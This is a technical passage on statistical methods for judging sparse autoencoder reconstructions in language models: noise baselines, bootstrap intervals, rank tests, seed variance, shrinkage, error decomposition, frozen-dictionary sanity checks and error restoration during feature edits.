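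Averaging ratios has another problem when each token gets only one random draw. Suppose the reconstruction does 0.02 nats of damage at some token, and the noise does either 0.01 or 0.03 with equal probability. The two are equally harmful on average, but the ratio of reconstruction damage to noise damage is 2 half the time and 0.67 the other half, so it averages 1.33. The SAE looks a third worse than noise only because the denominator varies.

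So the ratio of totals is the better headline number. But damage is very uneven across tokens, and a few badly damaged ones can dominate the sum. I'd also want to see the share of the SAE's total that comes from its worst 1% of tokens, and the median damage for the SAE and for each baseline.

### Why the text is the unit

Because an SAE can repeat the same error throughout a text, the damage at different tokens is correlated. When every position changes at once, the damage at a token also reflects the errors before it. A standard formula from survey statistics shows what this does to the sample size. If each text has $m$ tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the damage at two tokens of the same text, then $n$ tokens are worth only

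$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 100 texts of 128 tokens and a modest, invented correlation of 0.05. The 12,800 tokens are worth about 1,740, and the true standard error is 2.7 times what a formula for independent tokens would give.

The bootstrap handles this without an estimate of $\rho$. Each of 10,000 resamples draws $N$ texts with replacement from the original $N$ and recomputes the ratio of totals. The middle 95% of these ratios is the interval. Each text's SAE damage and baseline damages stay together in the resampling, because a text that is fragile under one displacement is often fragile under the others, and much of that shared variation cancels in the ratio. If several sequences come from one document, the bootstrap should resample whole documents rather than individual sequences.

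Recent studies of other interventions follow the same principle. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a direction to a model's activations changes how often it proposes harmful tool calls. Each condition had 800 responses (40 scenarios in five languages with four random seeds), but the scenarios fell into only 19 families of related requests, so *PRISM* resampled families. Zhang and colleagues grouped sentences that shared nouns, because using a sentence pair in both directions adds no new vocabulary. Zhou resampled individual buildings for the main intervals and whole earthquakes as a check.

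With as few as 19 groups, bootstrap intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow. The fix is to use more texts, since adding tokens to each text mostly doesn't help.

### How many random draws

Suppose the SAE's error at some token were just another random displacement. Among $B$ random draws and the error itself, the error would then be equally likely to hold any rank, which gives a simple test:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws at least as damaging as the error}}{1 + B}$$

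The 1 in the numerator counts the error itself, so $p$ can never be zero. With 19 draws it can't go below 0.05, and with 99 it can't go below 0.01. Someone who tests 12 layers and divides the usual 0.05 threshold by 12 needs at least 239 draws per layer for any result to reach the corrected threshold.

Zhou's study illustrates this limit. Switching off 256 neurons that responded to fear lowered the model's recognition of frightening images by 0.129. Zhou compared this with 20 random draws from each of four control families, and none of the draws lowered recognition by nearly as much. Each comparison gave $p = 0.048$, the minimum for 20 draws. Pooling all 80 draws gave $p = 0.012$, but pooling makes it unclear which alternative explanation the test rules out.

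The controls for adding a direction were more limited. At one strength, the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged by 0.622, while the largest increase from five random directions was 0.108. Even so, $p$ was 0.167, the smallest value five draws can give. At the strength used for the main result, the only random direction tested raised the share by 0.054, with an interval from −0.051 to 0.162. That interval came from resampling buildings, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary across random directions.

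Bonás and colleagues used three random directions per model and wrote that these were "not a calibrated random-direction significance test". With three draws, $p$ can't go below 0.25. But they published all three results each time, and these show that random directions can change a model's behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted directions raised the rate of harmful calls, while all three random directions lowered it by 10 to 15 percentage points.

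Their results also support using more than one kind of baseline. In Llama-3.1-70B, a direction carried over from the smaller model raised the rate by 27.5 points, and the random directions changed it by at most half a point. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points, an effect that drawing more random directions would not have revealed.

In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited selected weights in 21 language models to suppress or promote particular answers, and compared each edit with one random edit of the same size. The chosen edits succeeded 30.8% of the time on average and the random ones 3.1%. They note that this difference "does not measure uncertainty across repeated random controls". The average is still fairly informative because it covers thousands of edits with separately drawn random directions, but a single draw can't show whether any particular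 edit beat chance.

### One token or all tokens

The same distinction applies to SAE errors. For one token, each draw is one random displacement, and the error's rank among the draws shows whether it is unusual. Gurnee's 500 draws per token allow a $p$ as low as 0.002. But if the errors were no different from noise, about 50 of every 1,000 tokens would still have $p$ at or below 0.05. The useful result is therefore the whole distribution of ranks. If 30% of errors did more damage than 95% of their random draws, where chance predicts 5%, a substantial minority would be unusually harmful, whatever the average ratio.

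For all tokens together, one draw is a complete set of displacements, one for every token, and the test compares averages, which barely vary between draws. If the damage at a token has a mean of 0.1 nats and a standard deviation of 0.05 between draws, the average over 10,000 separately altered tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.0005. An SAE that does 2% more damage than the noise is then four standard deviations above the noise average and will do more damage than every draw. The $p$-value is as small as it can be even though the difference is too small to care about, so the ratio of the SAE's damage to the noise's damage matters more here than the $p$-value.

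This suggests a way to save computing time. A few draws over all the texts are enough to estimate the average, since each draw already contains thousands of directions. Ranks need hundreds of draws, but these can be limited to a random sample of tokens, altered one at a time.

### Rerunning the test and retraining the SAE

Chanin measured how much benchmark scores change when nothing about the SAE does. The audit ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

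$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and the $t$ value of 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| SAEBench score | Mean | $s$ | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text from five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
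| Removing a classifier's bias with 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Disabling one classifier but not others with 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

In the last row the threshold is nearly as large as the score. A threshold from one SAE also doesn't apply exactly to another, since $s$ varied by up to about a factor of two for most scores and by more for some. The audit gives no such figure for the scores based on splicing, so anyone who compares two SAEs by their ratio to noise should rerun the whole comparison a few times, with new texts and new draws, and calculate $s$ directly.

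None of this covers variation from training. Two SAEs trained the same way from different random seeds will have different errors, and resampling the text doesn't measure how different. Chanin trained four similar variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. Three random picks from four variants would all differ 37.5% of the time, so a researcher who used only one seed could easily have reported a best variant that came out ahead by luck.

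The splicing scores did better. KL divergence and cross-entropy were among only seven scores that distinguished the variants with confidence. They also separated four deliberately different SAEs more clearly than any benchmark that doesn't measure reconstruction. These results are encouraging for the numerator of the ratio, but they come from one layer of one model. Dividing by the damage from noise also adds a second source of error.

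One published SAE is enough for a claim about that SAE, but a claim about a training method requires several, and the sample size is then the number of SAEs. If three training runs give ratios of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the mean is 1.2 and its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7, however many tokens were used to compute each ratio.

### An invented example with four baselines

Suppose a researcher splices an SAE's reconstructions into layer 6 of a model on 2,000 held-out web texts, and the average KL divergence is 0.12 nats. Each baseline has 99 draws, matched in length at every token. The numbers are invented.

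| Baseline | Damage (nats) | SAE damage relative to it | 95% interval, resampling texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.04 | 3.0 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Covariance-shaped | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Real-difference | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.98–1.20 |
| Another token's rescaled error | 0.13 | 0.9 | 0.86–0.98 |

Suppose too that the reconstructions did more damage than all 99 draws of real-difference noise. The rank test then gives $p = 0.01$, even though the interval for that row includes 1. The two results can both be right because the rank test accounts for variation in the random directions with these 2,000 texts held fixed, while the interval accounts for variation in the texts.

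The researcher could write: "On this text, the reconstructions did 3.0 times as much damage as isotropic noise of the same length, 1.2 times as much as covariance-shaped noise, and about 1.1 times as much as real-difference noise. The last difference may not hold on other texts. Errors taken from other tokens did slightly more damage than the tokens' own errors."

Writing that "the SAE's errors are three times as harmful as random errors of the same size" would be an overstatement, because this is true of only one kind of random error. The other rows show that most of the gap depends on which kind is used.

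The opposite claim, that the SAE's errors are no worse than realistic noise, would also go too far, because an interval of 0.98 to 1.20 is compatible with 20% more damage. To claim that two things are equivalent, a researcher has to say in advance how large a difference would still be negligible, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Bonás and colleagues tried this with a margin of 7 percentage points for two ways of fitting their directions. All five intervals fell within the margin, but the researchers labelled the test exploratory because they had chosen the margin after seeing the main results.

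### What a report must state

- The model, layer, SAE and number format, and how many separately trained SAEs the result covers.
- The source of the texts, the number of documents and tokens, and the rule for excluding tokens.
- Whether the splice altered every position or one at a time.
- The damage in nats from the reconstructions and from each baseline, alongside the ratios.
- The recipe for each random direction, the quantity held equal, the realised lengths and the number of rejected draws.
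- The number of draws, and whether a draw means one token or a complete set.
- The method of averaging, and the unit resampled for the intervals.
- Any choice made after seeing the results.

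## What a gap over the baseline does and does not show

In the invented example, the SAE's errors did three times as much damage as isotropic noise and about 1.1 times as much as real-difference noise. The implications for the SAE depend on how the ratio varies across the baselines and on the absolute damage in nats, which the ratios leave out.

### What each result supports

If the errors do more damage than every baseline, including realistic noise, the SAE loses or distorts something that affects the model more than the size of the error suggests. Only this pattern would justify calling the errors "pathological", and even then it doesn't identify the cause.

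Lee and Heimersheim found that SAE errors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small were worse than isotropic noise but no worse than realistic noise. A result like this mostly shows which directions the model is sensitive to, and gives little information about the SAE.

If the errors do as much damage as realistic noise of the same length, then on average their direction is about as harmful as the noise's. This is only weak evidence that the reconstructions are faithful, because noise of that size may already do a lot of damage. Suppose noise of length 5 does 0.01 nats of damage and noise of length 15 does 0.09. Two SAEs with errors of those lengths could both have a ratio of 1, although one does nine times as much damage as the other.

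In an extreme case, a tool could ignore its input and return the activation of some unrelated token. Its error would be a displacement toward another real activation, which researchers have used as a baseline. The tool would score about 1 against that baseline, even though its output would give the later layers no information about the actual token.

Reconstruction errors that do less damage than every baseline lie mostly in directions to which the model is less sensitive. Ordinary SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so a researcher who gets this result with an ordinary SAE should first check whether the baseline noise is unrealistically damaging. End-to-end SAEs could produce such errors because their training penalizes changes to the model's output.

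Splicing in a reconstruction can improve the model's predictions. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), reconstructions with 64 active features scored 1.03 on loss recovered, where 1 matches the intact model. The loss still fell by 0.206 when the method chose the layer using the model's own top prediction instead of the correct token. The paper describes the effect as new, although *Prisma* had reported something similar for vision models. The lower loss does not make the reconstruction faithful in either case.

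### Why a good dictionary can do worse than noise

An SAE could have exactly the right dictionary and still make errors that do more damage than random noise. In the earlier hypothetical space of 100 dimensions, ten directions have curvature 10 and the other 90 have curvature 0.1. Suppose all the model's features lie in the ten sensitive directions. An SAE that has learned these features perfectly, but gets their amounts slightly wrong, makes errors only in those ten directions. At equal length, its errors do 9.2 times as much damage as isotropic noise and twice as much as covariance-shaped noise. A worse SAE that spreads its errors evenly over all 100 dimensions would do exactly as much damage as isotropic noise.

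One reader of Gurnee's results proposed testing this explanation by slightly changing the amounts of a reconstruction's active features, without activating any others, and comparing the damage with that of a random displacement of the same length. If the SAE's features are the directions the model uses, changing their amounts should do more damage.

The correct dictionary may not give the smallest error. Suppose two perpendicular features each have magnitude 1 when present. Both are present on 80% of tokens, and only the first is present on the rest. An SAE has two dictionary directions but can use only one per token.

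| Dictionary | Squared error, both present | Squared error, first only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two true features | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The first feature and a direction halfway between the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The incorrect dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly, but the second feature no longer has its own direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes this problem in trained SAEs. When an SAE is limited to too few active features at once, it mixes correlated features because this improves reconstruction. Allowing too many active features also leads to mixing. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs activate too few features.

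### Shrinkage and misjudged amounts

Gurnee's rescaling test showed that the reconstructions' reduced length did not cause the damage. But that test corrects only the length, and a sparsity penalty can also change the direction. The penalty described earlier subtracts the same $\lambda/2$ from every active feature, so weak features shrink by a larger fraction. If two perpendicular features have amounts 10 and 1, and $\lambda/2$ is 0.5, the reconstruction has amounts 9.5 and 0.5. Its angle to the stronger feature falls from 5.7° to 3.0°, and rescaling the whole vector can't restore the original angle.

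*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests for shrinkage feature by feature, using a method proposed by Gao and colleagues. The method keeps the features that the SAE selected for each activation, along with their directions, and refits the amount of each feature to minimise the squared error. For an SAE trained with the standard penalty, the new amounts were nearly a quarter larger on average and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. For a TopK SAE, refitting helped somewhat, but the average amount didn't change.

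Shrinkage plausibly contributes to Gurnee's gap, because he used SAEs trained with a penalty that causes it. But this evidence is about squared error, not damage to the model's output. Settling the question would require splicing in the refitted reconstructions and comparing them with noise of the same length as their new, shorter error.

Shrinkage explains less about newer SAEs. Engels and colleagues studied the public Gemma Scope SAEs and found reconstructions about 10% shorter than the original activations. That needn't indicate any bias. If no common rescaling can reduce the squared error, then with lengths measured from the mean,

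$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 = (1 - u)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained. An SAE that leaves 19% unexplained should therefore return reconstructions about 10% too short.

Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that chooses features and their amounts separately for each activation. With the same dictionary and number of active features, this reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%, so most of the error in these SAEs must come from something other than a poor choice of features or amounts.

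### Missing and dense features

An SAE with a limited dictionary leaves some features out. If the model uses a missing feature, its absence does more damage than noise spread over thousands of directions, particularly if later layers suppress such noise through error correction. Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger SAEs learn some features absent from smaller ones, so missing features are part of the error.

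Gurnee suggested that the sparsity penalty may drop dense features, which are active on most tokens. The position embeddings of GPT-2 small span roughly 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need about 20 active features to represent a token's exact position. An SAE limited to 64 active features per token would use nearly a third of them on position. Families of related features raise a similar difficulty, since a text about Central Park might also activate features for New York City, New York State and the United States.

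The standard penalty sets a feature to zero whenever its true amount is below $\lambda/2$. A feature that is weak but always present could therefore disappear from every reconstruction, even if later layers use it. Removing it would add little to the squared error if the amount is small, but could greatly change the model's output.

Engels and colleagues suggest giving the SAE a small extra channel that carries a few directions without any sparsity limit. This would also test whether dense features cause the gap. They would be a likely cause if the channel reduced the SAE's damage to the level of realistic noise and a random channel of the same width didn't.

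### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2025, divided the error into two parts:

$$e = Bx + n$$

$Bx$ is the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation $x$, and $n$ is the remainder. They call $Bx$ the linear error and $n$ the nonlinear error. They fitted the prediction on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested it on another 97,000.

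The linear part is the 15–72% of the error's variance mentioned earlier. The error's squared length was easier to predict, and a linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of its variance. Tokens that were hard for a small SAE also tended to be hard for a larger one.

Shrinkage can't explain all of this. If the predicted correction $Bx$ only fixed the reconstruction's length, it would be nearly parallel to the activation $x$, with a cosine close to 1 or −1. The measured cosine was about 0.5.

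In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Engels and colleagues propose that the linear part contains mostly features the SAE hasn't learned yet and any dense component of the activation. The nonlinear part would then be mostly error that the SAE itself introduces by estimating its learned features inaccurately.

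To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences fit the proposal but are small.

Another test of the method used artificial data with known errors. It used an SAE's reconstructions in place of activations and added Gaussian noise to imitate the dense and introduced errors. The estimated amounts of these two errors correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it depends on structure in the data that nobody fully understands.

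The loss measurements by Engels and colleagues are the most relevant to the comparison with noise. They removed one part of each reconstruction's error, spliced the result into the model, and measured how much of the added loss disappeared. Both parts contributed roughly in proportion to their size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

The quadratic formula for KL divergence suggests why the contributions can be added in this way. A regression leaves $n$ uncorrelated with $x$, so if the curvature $F$ were the same for every token, the cross term would vanish:

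$$\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(F B\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] B^\top\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(F\,\mathbb{E}[nn^\top]\right)$$

Contributions in proportion to squared size would then mean that the two parts lie in directions of similar average curvature.

SAE errors therefore depend on the input and recur across SAEs, so a researcher who labels them "noise" when analyzing a circuit may discard information the circuit uses. But the predictable part isn't much more harmful for its size than the rest, so predictability alone doesn't explain why the errors might do more damage than noise. The result also doesn't show that the errors are harmless, because both parts could be equally bad and still worse than noise. A more informative baseline could keep $Bx$ and replace only $n$ with realistic noise of the same length. If the damage stayed the same, the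 details of the nonlinear error wouldn't matter.

### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Low damage is evidence about the model's behavior, not about whether the dictionary contains the model's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with a different random baseline. They trained SAEs while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values, rather than adding random noise to activations.

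- A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions, and training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that score each feature, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary directions.

The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary with 73,728 directions and an average of 160 active features. The classification score is the accuracy of predicting a property of the text from one feature. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, such as changing the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the city's language as French.

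| SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-shaped directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one. When Korznikov and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, the soft-frozen SAEs degraded the model's performance about as little as fully trained older ReLU SAEs did, and sometimes less.

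Their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline achieves all of those scores. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on classification in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30.

The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature $f$. The direction $0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Training can therefore move a random direction much closer to a real feature, though not all the way.

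A stricter version addresses part of this objection. If each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting point, one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of only 0.31 with that feature. The editing score was still 0.681 and the classification score 0.637, although the variance explained fell to 0.691. So these benchmarks give high scores to dictionaries that are extremely unlikely to contain the model's own features.

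### Good reconstruction with almost no correct features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data where they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 dictionary directions and a target of 20 active features, so it could in principle have learned the true dictionary.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any learned direction. An SAE can explain this much variance with the wrong directions partly because there are about $5 \times 10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 directions from 3,200, and some combination will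 usually come fairly close to a given point in 100 dimensions.

Ordinary TopK was the exception and recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

TopK's success may also depend on choosing the right number of active features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% with 20 active features to 23.4% with 50. In the Gemma experiments, TopK SAEs with frozen parts were again competitive with fully trained ones. The synthetic features occurred independently, unlike those in a real model, so the recovery rates themselves may not carry over to real models.

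Real SAEs can also differ greatly even when they reconstruct activations equally well. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with one trained to match the direction of activations. When both explained the same amount of variance, the standard SAE was 14.6% worse at classifying text from a few features. Only 13.4% of its active features mainly encoded direction, and most of the others responded to the length of the activation. Comparing each SAE's damage with that of matched noise might miss this difference entirely.

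### Whether the effects of features add up

Researchers often want to combine features, for example to explain a behavior as the sum of several contributions. A reconstruction adds features, but the later layers are nonlinear, so their effects on the output may not add up. Removing either of two features alone might have little effect because the other compensates, while removing both might have a large effect.

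Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this matters. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features, removed hundreds of different subsets, and recorded a behavior such as the preference for the correct verb. They then fitted a model in which each retained feature contributes a fixed amount:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

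Here $S$ is the set of retained features and $g(S)$ is the behavior. The share of the variance in $g$ that this sum does not explain measures how much the features interact.

The random baseline mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that spanned the same space and had the same total. The original features combined more additively than the mixtures in all 18 settings. On subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the sum left 2% of the variance unexplained for SAE features and 12% for the mixtures. This is some evidence that SAE directions are more than an arbitrary way to divide up an activation.

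But better reconstruction didn't make the sum more accurate. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B, using 1,800 prompt-level measurements for each of three behaviors. They measured how often the sum wrongly predicted whether removing a subset would raise or lower the behavior, and how much was lost by choosing the subset it ranked highest. The correlations between these failures and the variance left unexplained by the reconstruction ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. The comparison covers only one site in a small model, but it doesn't support using reconstruction quality as a proxy for the sum's accuracy.

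Additivity also depends on the kind of edit. When Ma and colleagues added 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B instead of removing features already present, the sum of the individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

### Adding the error back before editing features

Someone who edits a feature usually wants to know what the edit does, not what the SAE's reconstruction error does. If splicing in the unedited reconstruction adds 0.1 nats of loss and the edit adds another 0.02, the error could easily obscure the edit. Many researchers therefore restore the error first. Because $e$ is the reconstruction minus the original, "adding the error back" means subtracting $e$ here:

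$$x' = \hat{x}' - e = x + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

The edited amounts are $f_i'$, and $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction they produce. Only the difference between the old and new amounts changes the activation, so if the amounts stay the same, the activation is exactly the original.

*ESSI* (2026) uses this method to remove concepts from an image generator. Ma and colleagues also changed only the selected features and left the reconstruction error as it was. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that restoring the error isolates the effect of the edit but doesn't guarantee that the edited activation is natural. They recommend further controls, such as random edits of the same size and naturally occurring replacement values.

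Adding an SAE's reconstruction error back to its output prevents an experiment from showing whether the reconstruction is faithful. Even a very poor SAE then does no damage, because whatever its dictionary misses stays in the activation, where later layers can still use it.

For example, in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied image models that add position information at the input, and found about 20 SAE features that encode an image patch's row or column. In one model, a simple classifier could read a patch's exact position from the activations 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 22.9% when they spliced in the reconstruction with these features set to zero. When they added the reconstruction error back, accuracy was 57–93% across the four models they tested, so much of the position information was in the error.

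That doesn't mean the models relied on the information in the error. With the error restored, removing the features still lowered image classification accuracy by 16–22 percentage points, which was 14–19 points more than removing random features that were active about as often and as strongly. Running the edit both with and without the error let Mannes and colleagues tell whether information affects the model's output or is merely readable.

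Restoring the error can't help when the reconstruction is already perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a proof that infinitely many SAEs can perfectly reconstruct activations lying along a single direction $v$, using features that are nearly perpendicular to it. For example, two dictionary directions could each have a cosine of 0.1 with $v$ and have opposite components perpendicular to it. The SAE can then reconstruct an activation of length $a$ by giving each direction a coefficient of $5a$, because the perpendicular components cancel. Splicing in this reconstruction does no damage, but removing one of the two features moves the activation by five times its own length, mostly perpendicular to $v$.
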